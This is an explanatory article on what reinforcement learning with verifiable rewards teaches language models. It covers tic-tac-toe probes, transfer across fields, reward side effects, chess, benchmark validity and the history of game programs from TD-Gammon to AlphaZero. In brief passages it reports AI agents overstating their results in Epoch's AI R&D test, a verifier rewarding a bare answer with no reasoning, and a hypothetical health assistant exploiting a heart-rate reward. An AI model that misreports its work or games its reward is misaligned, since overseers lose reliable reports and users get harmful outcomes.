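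This is weaker evidence than it seems that RLVR can build something new if the problems are hard enough. The model with the most new features was also the worst at mathematics, scoring 65.0% on MATH-500 against 72.2% for a model trained on all the problems. Many of the patterns that hard problems reinforced were superficial, such as the letters that name points in geometry. In one case, the verifier rewarded the model for answering a geometry problem with "40" and no reasoning. A new feature therefore isn't necessarily useful. The count also shows only that the 35 features grew, so some may have been present before training.

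### What a model learns about tic-tac-toe

Tic-tac-toe is small enough that we can list the concepts a model would need, which is hard to do exactly for mathematics. Only 5,478 positions can arise in play, and a simple program can work out the best moves in each. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, used GRPO to train three small language models on the game and examined their activations during training.

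Training greatly improved their play. The best model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose a best move in 8% of positions before training and in up to 76% afterwards. Formatting can't explain this, because the researchers forced the untrained model to use the required format. Memorising positions can't explain it either, because the model scored 71.9% on whole groups of related positions that the researchers kept out of the training data, and 72.9% on positions it had practised. In full games, the untrained model lost 121 of 160 by making an illegal or unreadable move, while the trained model never did so in 154 games.

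Yet the skill depended on how the researchers presented the board. When they drew it in text characters instead of describing it in words, accuracy fell from 73% to 44%. Some of this drop must come from failing to read which squares were free, because a version of the model that had learned to make any legal move succeeded every time with boards in words but only 66% of the time with drawn ones. Replacing X and O with other symbols lowered accuracy much less.

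Symmetry is a better test of whether the model understands the game. When a board is rotated or reflected, the best move rotates or reflects with it. The model's moves on such pairs of boards corresponded only 56.7% of the time for positions in its training data and 57.7% for others. Even when each board had just one best move, so that a perfect player's moves would always correspond, the model's did for only about 60% of pairs. That is more than chance would produce, since a model that finds 62% of these moves, as this one did, would get both boards right only 38% of the time if its successes were unrelated. But this may only mean that some positions are easy in any orientation.

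Nagar and Tan then used probes to see what the model represented. A probe scores 0.5 if it does no better than guessing and 1 if it is always right.

| Property of the position | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Early, middle or late in the game | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Possible or impossible in real play | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Pattern along a row, column or diagonal | 0.861 | 0.856 |
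| Strategic situation, such as having to block | 0.686 | 0.684 |

After training, the model was about nine times as likely to find a best move, but the probe for strategic situations recovered no more information than before. Training did change how prominently the model represented information that anyone could read off the board. In the middle layers, its representations became organised much more strongly by the stage of the game and less strongly by whose turn it was.

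However, this reorganisation may not be what improved the model's play. Nagar and Tan took 100 pairs of boards that differed in the position of one piece and had different best moves. While the model was working on one board, they replaced its activation at the token where it gives its answer with the activation from the other board. In layer 25 of 28, this made the model play the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without the replacement. The replacement had no effect in layers 13, 17 and 21. The decision had evidently reached that token by layer 25, but the experiment doesn't show where the model worked it out, which could have been at other tokens earlier on.

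The impossible boards are the most striking case of information that a model contains but does not act on. A probe separated them perfectly from real ones, yet the model kept playing as usual. Nagar and Tan rightly treat this as only an illustration. Nobody had trained the model to flag impossible boards, and many of them have the wrong number of pieces, which a probe can detect without any information about the rules.

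On a model-based account, understanding the game requires an internal model of how it works, including threats and symmetry. These results are evidence against that kind of understanding in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but they do not rule it out. The probes tested only concepts the researchers had thought of, in 11 of the 28 layers. They also read the activations at the end of the prompt, so they would not detect a threat the model worked out while writing its chain of thought.

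The written reasoning contains plans of this sort. In one case, the model wrote that if Player 2 took a certain square, Player 1 would have to block, which would let Player 2 force a win. It chose the best available move, but in the same passage it miscounted the pieces and put some in the wrong rows.

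## How far the gains carry beyond the rewarded tasks

The tic-tac-toe model did about as well on positions it had never practised as on familiar ones, but much worse when the researchers drew the board instead of describing it. A skill can therefore carry over to new problems without carrying over to a new format, so it matters which of the two a study tested.

The weakest test uses new problems of the same kind. The girl who divides fractions by rule can work out 8 ÷ ¼ without having seen it before. This shows she hasn't memorised a list of answers, but she needs only the rule to do it.

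A harder test poses the same problem in a different form. The question about half-litre glasses is 6 ÷ ½ put into words, and the pupil gets it wrong. A pupil who got it right would probably have connected the calculation with what it represents, which a model-based account of understanding requires.

Researchers can also test whether the gains carry over to a different field, such as whether a pupil's practice with fractions helps her with chemistry. On a behavioural account, such breadth is a large part of what understanding means. On the other accounts, it is harder to interpret, because the practice may only have taught her to read questions carefully and check her work.

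### From mathematics to other fields

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with imitation of worked solutions, using the same base model, Qwen3-14B, and the same mathematics problems. For imitation, a larger Qwen model wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept only those with the right final answer. One version imitated long reasoning and another imitated short solutions. Reinforcement learning used GRPO and rewarded correct answers.

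| Qwen3-14B | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitating long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Imitating short solutions | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

Each figure is the average of four benchmarks. "Other reasoning" covers science, medicine, programming and planning. "Other tasks" includes answering questions in a conversation, following instructions and spotting invented facts. The paper lists the reinforced model's average for other reasoning as 60.0, but the four scores average 51.0.

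Some of these changes are too large to be changes in ability. The base model scored 10.7% on the planning test, which is lower than guessing would score on its yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. The model was probably failing to give its answers in the expected form. Without that test, the advantage of reinforcement learning grows. It raises the average for other reasoning from 36.6 to 46.2, while imitation of long reasoning raises it only to 37.5. The imitating models' scores of about 3% on spotting invented facts must also come mostly from unreadable answers. Their drop from 69% to about 42% on following instructions is better evidence of real damage, because that test partly measures whether a model keeps to a requested form.

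So reinforcement learning in mathematics helped somewhat outside mathematics and did little harm, at least in this model. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested more combinations. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 5,000 problems from one of four fields at a time, then tested it on all four. The logic problems were about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

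| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Training on logic problems improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics problems did, but training on mathematics raised its logic score only from 21% to 30%. A general gain in reasoning should have helped in both directions. Yang and colleagues suspect that the base model had seen a great deal of mathematics in pretraining, so almost any reinforcement learning would bring out what it had learned. In line with this, random rewards raised another Qwen model's score on the same mathematics benchmark by 21 points.

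The science gains are smaller than they look. After training on mathematics, the model scored 19.6% on the science test, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It may have learned only to put its answers where the scoring program could find them. When Yang and colleagues trained the model on science first and then on mathematics, its science score dropped from 38.3% to 25.4%, so reinforcement learning can evidently also erase earlier gains.

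The result in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues, 2026) is harder to explain by format. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on puzzles, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, imitation added 7 points to pass@32 and ordinary reinforcement learning added another 6. The full recipe raised pass@32 from 16% to 36%. The team attributes this to habits of calculating and then checking, which are useful for both puzzles and mathematics. If so, the model learned a way of working from the puzzles rather than any mathematics, and it learned about as much from imitation as from ordinary reinforcement learning.

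### Side effects of the reward

The gains that carry over also depend on details of the reward that don't show up in the score on the rewarded task. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to disprove false mathematical statements, each made by removing one condition from a theorem. For instance, "every prime greater than 2 is odd" becomes false without "greater than 2", and the counterexample is 2. A short program for each statement checked whether the model's counterexample met the remaining conditions and violated the conclusion.

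The team first fine-tuned the model on 1,000 correct counterexamples. Because every statement in the training data was false, the model learned to dispute true statements too. When asked directly about 347 true theorems, it called 70% of them false, up from 2.6% before fine-tuning. It tried to refute one true theorem, about sequences of continuous functions, with a textbook counterexample that doesn't meet one of the theorem's conditions.

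Reinforcement learning then reversed this loss, although it too used only false statements. In the counterexample format, imitation had cut the share of true theorems that the model recognised as true from 27% to 0%. Reinforcement learning raised it to 66% when the model was rewarded only for breaking the conclusion, but to just 33% when it got partial credit for meeting some of the conditions. Yet the two versions did about equally well on the rewarded task, scoring 46% and 49%.

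Zouak and colleagues have a convincing explanation. The model could either give a counterexample or answer "none", meaning that no counterexample exists. Under the simple reward, "none" and a wrong counterexample both scored zero, so the model could keep "none" as an option when it was unsure. Partial credit rewarded wrong counterexamples and penalised "none", which trained the model to always offer a counterexample. In one run, the model trained with the simple reward answered "none" for 65% of the true theorems and only 10% of the false statements, so it wasn't just answering "none" more often regardless of the statement.

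The reinforced models also did better on ordinary school problems, scoring 88% on GSM8K, compared with 83% for the original model and 82% after imitation. Their advantage over the original model on true theorems is less impressive than it seems, because that model usually ran out of space before giving a verdict when asked directly. The team always started reinforcement learning from a model already trained by imitation, so the study can't show what reinforcement learning would have done alone.

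### Chess

Chess programs can grade any move almost instantly, so chess ought to suit RLVR as well as mathematics does. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 19,200 positions from chess puzzles. One version rewarded only the best move, while the other set the reward to a separate chess network's estimate of the chance of winning after the model's move.

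The right-or-wrong reward failed completely on two of the three models. The graded reward worked better, but every model levelled off at 25–30% of puzzles solved, while human experts solve 60–80%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of chess reasoning from OpenAI's o3 before reinforcement learning didn't raise that limit.

Hwang and colleagues then tested what the models knew about chess without this training. Given a position and up to five moves, none of the models wrote down the resulting position correctly. This test is harsh because it requires a compact notation in which slips are easy. But the versions tuned for chat also chose the better of two moves only 52–54% of the time, barely better than chance. The team concludes that reinforcement learning can't make up for knowledge that pretraining never supplied.

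Fine-tuning can supply that knowledge. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 120 million tokens of chess data before using reinforcement learning. The model then beat gpt-oss-120b, a much larger open model from OpenAI, on several chess tests. The earlier plateau therefore seems to come from too little chess in the training, which a thousand examples of how to reason about the game did not make up for.

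The type of chess data used for fine-tuning also mattered. When the data gave only the best move in each position, reinforcement learning improved the model's moves, but its written reasoning often led to a different move from the one it played. When the data gave sequences of several good moves, the reasoning mostly matched the move, and the scores were about as high. Another language model judged whether the reasoning and the move matched. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the sequences taught the model how positions develop, which would count as understanding on a model-based account, but they didn't look inside the model to check.

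Reinforcement learning also made false statements about the board less common, although the reward didn't depend on them. The final model was good at choosing single moves but did poorly in full games against o3. The team had trained it mainly on positions from the middle and end of games, and suspects that it played the openings badly.

### The same problem in a changed form

GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark, made changed-form tests well known by altering details such as the names and numbers in school word problems. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites it among several studies in which seemingly meaningless changes shifted scores drastically. Those studies tested models that are now old, so their figures don't represent the state of the art.

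A more demanding test gives a model rules that can't have appeared in its training data. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to several models and asked them to write in those languages, without giving any examples. They designed the rules so that a "stochastic parrot", a system that only recombines familiar patterns of words, would give wrong answers.

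In one test, the prompt listed letter pairs that are rare in English. When it said that the pairs were the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language, they made up 57% of the letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical story. When it asked for an ordinary English story instead, they made up about 0.2%. Two other models showed a similar contrast. If the models had merely echoed their prompts, the pairs would have been common in the English stories too.

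The hardest tests were translations between two invented systems. In one test, the ending *-qw* marked the past tense in the first system and the future in the second, so copying it would change the meaning. Another had about 17 rules, and the correct answer, mostly numbers and punctuation, shared no characters with the prompt. On this second test, Qwen3 typically scored 0.65 for similarity when it wrote out its reasoning, where 1 is a perfect match. GPT-4o came next with 0.06, and two open models scored 0.

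Qwen3 with reasoning sometimes produced translations that matched the answer key exactly. These matches are strong evidence that the model used the content of the rules, since neither copying nor common word patterns would produce them. They are also a good argument against the claim that language models can only reuse surface patterns. Zimmerman and colleagues rightly present them as proof that models can abstract in this way, without claiming that this equals human understanding. The steep drop in performance on the more unusual translation shows how much the models still relied on familiar forms.

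These are older models too, and the current ones are much better in unfamiliar settings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model must explore unfamiliar environments and work out how to solve them. According to Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels.

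Yet small changes in a task's form can still matter a great deal. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked 205 models to count identical items in a row. One frontier model could reliably count the letter *a* up to 89 when commas separated the letters, but only up to 19 when the separator was a section sign (§). Across all the models, the typical limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Turning on reasoning did not change the median limit, although it used about 224 times as many tokens. The separator mattered less than the choice of model, since better counters mostly stayed ahead whatever the symbols.

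### Whether a failure shows a lack of understanding

People also fail at problems they can solve in another form. In the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task, people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". Most get it wrong, but most get it right when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over a certain age, although the logic is the same. Few would conclude that the people who failed the first version don't understand the word "if".

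A single failure is therefore weak evidence that a model, or a person, doesn't understand. The model may be unable to read the new form, as was partly the case with the drawn tic-tac-toe boards, or the input may be too long. Dai and Fan examined six open models and found that when the input was too long for a model to answer correctly, its early layers still carried a rough signal of the count, but its later layers no longer turned that signal into the right answer.

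Someone could blame format or length for any failure, so this defence needs separate evidence, such as a test of whether the model can read the board. The human comparison doesn't excuse every failure either. A person who can count 89 letters separated by commas can count 89 separated by section signs, and with a pencil can count practically any number. A counting skill that depends on the separator is narrower than what people usually mean by knowing how to count.

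### When a score supports a claim about an ability

Psychologists have long had a similar problem with questionnaires and intelligence tests. They say a test has construct validity if it measures the trait it is supposed to measure. Kearns, who traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl, applies it to language models. Users care much more about whether a model can do mathematics than about how it does on one mathematics benchmark, because they may want it to file their taxes or teach their children.

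A score of 90% on a mathematics test supports the claim that the model will do about as well on similar problems under similar conditions, provided that it hadn't seen the test. The broader claim that it can do mathematics also requires that the problems cover what people mean by mathematics, that the score not depend on the answer format, and that models with high scores do well on other tasks that need mathematics. Conclusions drawn from low scores have to meet the same standard. For example, a science score below the level of guessing is very weak evidence about a model's ability in science.

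Combining many benchmarks helps measure general ability, but less than one might hope. Kearns found that the standard statistical methods for doing this tend to measure model size instead. A method that separated size from ability was better at predicting scores on benchmarks it hadn't used.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, compared benchmark scores with its own daily work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average.

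In a second round in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark scores. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt. The top two have similar index scores, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the real tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The index is evidently a poor guide to which of two leading models will do this kind of work better. But Epoch's tasks are few and come from one small organisation, so using them to measure work in general would also raise a validity problem.

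*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test closer to invention. Epoch asked AI agents to find a new training method that would improve models as much as a recent one by human researchers, which the agents had never seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, the best agent achieved 15% of the human method's gain. The agents' write-ups also overstated their results. The test had a single target, so it can't show how the same agents would do on other research problems. Leading models have meanwhile solved famous open problems in mathematics. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

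Hong and colleagues give three reasons why models can do better on benchmarks than in real work. Benchmark designers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. RLVR would also naturally favour easily graded tasks, because it can only reward what a program can check. These reasons alone don't show that RLVR produces models that are good at tests and worse at work.

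The Epoch results can't establish that RLVR caused the gains. The models Epoch tested also went through pretraining and other training that their developers barely describe, and any of these could be responsible, as could the software that lets the models use files and tools. To find out, someone would have to test two copies of one model on the same tasks, with only one copy trained with RLVR. For the leading closed models, only the developers could do this.

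## How game-playing programs came to beat the best humans

Board-game programs show what reinforcement learning can do without pretraining. The strongest ones started with only random parameters and the rules of the game, and learned the rest by playing. People who expect reinforcement learning to make language models better than human experts often cite these programs as a precedent, but whether the precedent is a good one depends on how the programs became so strong.

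### TD-Gammon

In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a small neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. The network estimated each side's chance of winning from a given position. It chose a move by scoring the position that each legal move would produce and playing the move with the best score.

A normal game lasts 50 to 60 moves and produces a single result, so it is hard to tell which moves deserve the credit. As Tesauro (1995) explains in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, the network learned from its own later predictions. Suppose it gives White a 60% chance of winning and, one move later, a 70% chance. The later estimate is usually better because the game is closer to its end, so the training raises the earlier one a little. Some of the change may be luck with the dice, but that averages out over many games. Only the last estimate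 in a game is compared with the actual result. The rule for changing the parameters w after move t is

wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ

Y is the estimate, ∇Yₖ is the change in parameters that would raise the estimate made at move k, and α sets the size of the step. The sum runs over all the moves so far, and λ, a number from 0 to 1, controls how far back the correction reaches. If λ is 0.5, the estimate from three moves earlier gets an eighth of the correction.

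At first both sides moved at random, and games could last thousands of moves. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit exposed enemy pieces and protect its own. After 200,000 games, a version that saw only the raw board played about as well as Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. The versions that challenged the world's best players also used features designed by hand, such as the strength of a blockade. The last of these lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point over 40 games.

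TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For 30 years, nearly all experts had played certain opening rolls with a risky move called slotting. After TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different move, a few top players tried it in tournaments, and slotting virtually disappeared.

Tesauro attributed part of the program's success to the dice, which force it into a wide variety of positions. Without dice, a program that plays itself may reach only a narrow range of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself. Earlier experiments in checkers and Go had run into this problem.

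### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its engineers wrote down what makes a chess position good, drawing on chess books and on known weaknesses of computer play. The program then used these criteria to evaluate about 200 million positions per second on 480 special chips.

The program searched with a method called alpha-beta, which skips moves that can't affect the choice. If the program has found one move that keeps the game level, and a second move allows the opponent to win a queen, it doesn't need to examine the opponent's other replies to the second move.

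This approach did not carry over to Go. A chess position has about 35 legal moves and a Go position about 250, so looking four moves ahead means about 1.5 million lines of play in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. Go positions were also hard to evaluate with hand-written rules. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, no scientist found rules of thumb that worked well.

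### AlphaGo's start from human games

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, solved both problems with neural networks. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how the team built AlphaGo in stages. They first trained a policy network on 30 million positions from human games, until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. They then improved a copy of it through self-play, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

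A second network, the value network, learned to predict the winner from a position. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, because successive positions in a game are nearly identical and share one outcome. The team therefore trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game.

During a match, AlphaGo used both networks in a tree search, which explores possible continuations move by move. The policy network narrowed the search to promising moves, and AlphaGo evaluated the resulting positions using the value network and quick simulated games. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

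Of all these programs, the 2016 AlphaGo is the most like a language model trained with RLVR. It first learned to imitate people, and self-play then adjusted its policy with the same kind of policy gradient that RLVR uses. The self-play network was the stronger player, but the search worked better with the network that had only imitated people. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. The same variety may help a base model overtake its RLVR-trained version after a few hundred attempts, the result at issue in the pass@k dispute.

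### The AlphaGo Zero loop

DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. Unlike AlphaGo, it trained without human games. It used a single network, starting from random parameters, in place of the earlier two. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the training.

1. The network looks at the position and gives each legal move a probability, p. It also estimates the result, v, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to +1 (a certain win).
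2. The program runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. Each one follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the value to the running average of every move along the line.
3. The program turns the number of visits to each move into a new set of probabilities, π. If 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations began with a certain move, its π is 0.75. The program picks its move according to π for the first 30 moves of the game and plays the most visited move after that.
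4. The game ends, and the rules determine the winner. Every position in the game gets a label z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
5. Training adjusts the network so that p moves closer to π and v moves closer to z. The improved network then guides the search in new games.

The search in step 2 has to divide its time between moves that look good and moves it has hardly tried. At each position, it follows the move with the highest Q + U, where Q is the average value found for the move so far and

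U = C × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

P is the probability the network gave the move, and C is a constant. Suppose C is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. Move A has P = 0.5, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10. Move B has P = 0.1, 4 visits and an average value of 0.05. Then A scores 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16 and B scores 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.25, so the search explores B next, even though A has the higher average so far.

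Step 5 minimises this loss:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

- **(z − v)²** is the error in the predicted result. If the network estimated 0.2 and the player won, it is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64.
- **−πᵀ log p** multiplies the logarithm of each move's p by its π, adds up the products and reverses the sign. Suppose the network gave three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the search changed them to 0.2, 0.75 and 0.05. The term is then 1.12. It would fall to its minimum, 0.69, if the network matched the search exactly.
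- **c‖θ‖²** is the sum of the squared parameters times a small constant, 0.0001. It discourages large parameters, which helps to prevent the network from memorising its training games.

The loop works because the search usually finds better moves than the network proposes. The network learns to propose these moves without searching, so the next search starts from better proposals. Search was still important at the end of training. After a longer run of 40 days, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search, but its network alone was rated 3,055, slightly below the program that beat Fan Hui. On this scale, a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three games out of four.

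### The results against earlier programs

After training for 72 hours on 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It ran on one machine with four of Google's AI chips for the match, while the older program used 48. Training took far more hardware. At 0.4 seconds per move and about 150 moves per game, the 4.9 million games would have taken nine years if played one after another, so more than 1,100 must have been running at once.

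Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught player was beating it within the first 24 hours of training.

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, training a separate network for each. DeepMind first described it in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave fuller results in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. The chess program trained for nine hours, using 5,000 chips to generate games. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest.

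Stockfish, like Deep Blue, relied on hand-written evaluation and examined 60 million positions per second, a thousand times as many as AlphaZero. The two ran on very different hardware, so nobody can say exactly how fair the match was, but AlphaZero also won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

### Why self-play could leave human play behind

A program that copies experts is unlikely to learn a move that experts consider bad. In self-play, the reward depends only on who wins, which the rules determine exactly. TD-Gammon could therefore learn to prefer an opening play that backgammon experts, who had used a different play called slotting for 30 years, would have marked as a mistake.

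A program also needs only computing time to play more games. A person playing ten games of Go a day would need more than 1,300 years to play 4.9 million.

The opponent's strength also matters. A beginner who plays only against a champion loses every game and learns little about which moves were better. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes how each small improvement in the program also raises the quality of the games it learns from. Every game has one winner and one loser, however strong the two sides are, whereas a language model's attempts at a problem can all succeed or all fail.

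Finally, search gives the network better moves to learn from than it would have chosen itself. Without search, reinforcement learning can only change how often the network plays moves it already tries.

The danger that Tesauro described, a strategy that works only against itself, persisted in Go. Go has no dice, so DeepMind added random noise to the network's proposed moves at the start of each search to ensure the program could try any legal move. This was enough to produce superhuman play, but it left some weaknesses, and opponents trained to exploit superhuman Go programs have since beaten them.

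### How far the precedent fits language models

| | AlphaGo Zero | Typical RLVR on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting knowledge | The rules and the symmetry of the board | Pretraining on an enormous amount of human text |
| Exploration | Search and added noise | Random draws from the model's own probabilities |
| What the check covers | Winning, which is the whole aim | A final answer or a set of tests, which can miss bad reasoning or faulty code |
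| World | Closed: the program can simulate every consequence | Closed for formal proofs, partly open for code, open for most other work |
| Search during training | 1,600 simulations before each move | Usually none |
| Source of new challenges | An opponent that improves | Problems that developers collect or generate |

Game-playing programs and language models start with different knowledge, but this weakens the analogy between them less than one might expect. Two Go programs that move at random still finish their game, and one of them wins, which gives them a result to learn from even at the start. A language model needs pretraining to get any reward. But pretraining also makes it much harder to show that a solution is new, because the model may have learned it from human text. AlphaGo Zero can't have copied its moves from people.

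The lack of search is a more serious problem for anyone who expects RLVR to take a model beyond what it could already do. Search lets AlphaGo Zero learn from moves that its network alone would rarely have chosen, whereas ordinary RLVR learns from answers the model already writes. This fits the finding that on familiar problems RLVR mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. A model can still do a form of search in its chain of thought by trying an approach, rejecting it and trying another, although no separate program tracks which approaches worked.

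Outside mathematics and games, it matters most whether the check measures what people want and whether a simulator can reproduce the world. Winning is all anyone wants from a Go program, but a coding model that passes the tests may still have written a bad program, and no simulator can show what will happen when thousands of people use that program.

Systems that write formal proofs are much more similar to game-playing programs. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes a common arrangement, in which a model receives a right-or-wrong reward for completed proofs and a tree search explores possible steps. DeepMind's AlphaProof added a value network like AlphaZero's. The unfinished proof serves as the board, each proof step is a move, and the proof checker Lean enforces the rules.

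*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) explains how DeepMind adapted the search for AlphaProof. A proof step can split a problem into parts, such as cases for even and odd numbers, and the step succeeds only if every part has a proof. DeepMind also pretrained AlphaProof's network on code and mathematics. AlphaProof then trained on a large collection of problems that software had translated into formal language, rather than against an improving opponent. It could also continue its reinforcement learning on a single hard problem while trying to solve it. Together with a geometry program, it reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, *Aristotle* (2025) reported gold-medal-level performance with a system that combines informal reasoning, proof search and Lean.

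These systems narrow the gap in exploration, search and reliable checking by working in a closed world. Their success is therefore weak evidence about tasks that nobody can state formally.

### The "era of experience"

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that the precedent will extend to open-ended tasks. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton developed the learning method behind TD-Gammon. They think imitating human data can't produce superhuman ability in many important fields, and that useful data is running out in mathematics, coding and science. They also argue that relying on human judges limits a system, because it can't discover a better strategy if its judges don't recognise it as better, and the slotting story illustrates this problem.

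They propose instead that AI agents learn from the consequences of their own actions over months or years. The rewards would be "grounded", meaning they come from measurements of the world. A health assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. Their main evidence that this change has begun is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and then generated 100 million more.

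Silver and Sutton also cite DeepSeek's work on R1, but this is weaker support because RLVR on familiar mathematics seems to add too few new abilities to bear out their argument. AlphaProof is a better example, but like every game program, it had an exact check and unlimited practice. Silver and Sutton concede that earlier agents failed to move from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones. They expect new agents to succeed because these can act in the real world, through computers and other devices, and can use many kinds of reward.

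But a reward based on many measurements can still be wrong. An assistant rewarded for a lower resting heart rate could recommend a drug that slows the heart. Silver and Sutton propose that a neural network combine the measurements according to the user's goal, and that the user's feedback correct it over time. This network would be another learned judge, with the same weakness that led DeepSeek to avoid such judges for mathematics. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post that accepts most of their forecast, points out that misleading feedback could make a flawed reward worse. Silver and Sutton accept that perfect alignment is not guaranteed, and compare the process to people setting goals for each other and revising them when someone exploits them.

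Practice is also slow outside a simulator, as Tesauro noted in 1995 when he considered robots and financial markets. A health assistant that had to wait three months to find out whether its advice had worked would need about 1.2 million users for a year to get as many results as AlphaGo Zero got in three days. A large company could find that many users, but it couldn't let the assistant start by giving random advice, the way AlphaGo Zero started by playing random moves. Silver and Sutton say that slow drug trials might make AI safer, because they would limit how fast it could improve itself. Slow trials also make it unlikely that progress in medicine will be nearly as fast as it was in Go, unless someone builds a simulator accurate enough to replace most of them.

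## What game-playing programs represent and where they fail

AlphaZero learned chess without any human games and beat Stockfish, a program into which people had written chess knowledge, such as the importance of a safe king. The victory does not show whether AlphaZero's network had learned the same kind of knowledge or works in a way no chess player would recognise. Researchers have since found human chess concepts inside such networks. They have also found positions that the strongest Go programs get badly wrong.

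### Human chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to test which human concepts they could read from AlphaZero's network. Some of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, whose hand-written evaluation scores king safety, threats and piece mobility. The team, which included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, wrote 116 more, including forks, pins and pawn structure.

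Each layer of AlphaZero's network produces 16,384 numbers for a position. Each probe was a weighted sum of a small fraction of these numbers, kept deliberately simple so that it could compute little about chess itself. The team trained a separate probe for each concept, at each of 20 layers and at many points during AlphaZero's training, using positions from human games. As controls, it trained probes on the raw board and probes to predict random numbers. If a probe predicts a concept better from an inner layer than from the raw board, the network's computation must have made the concept easier to extract.

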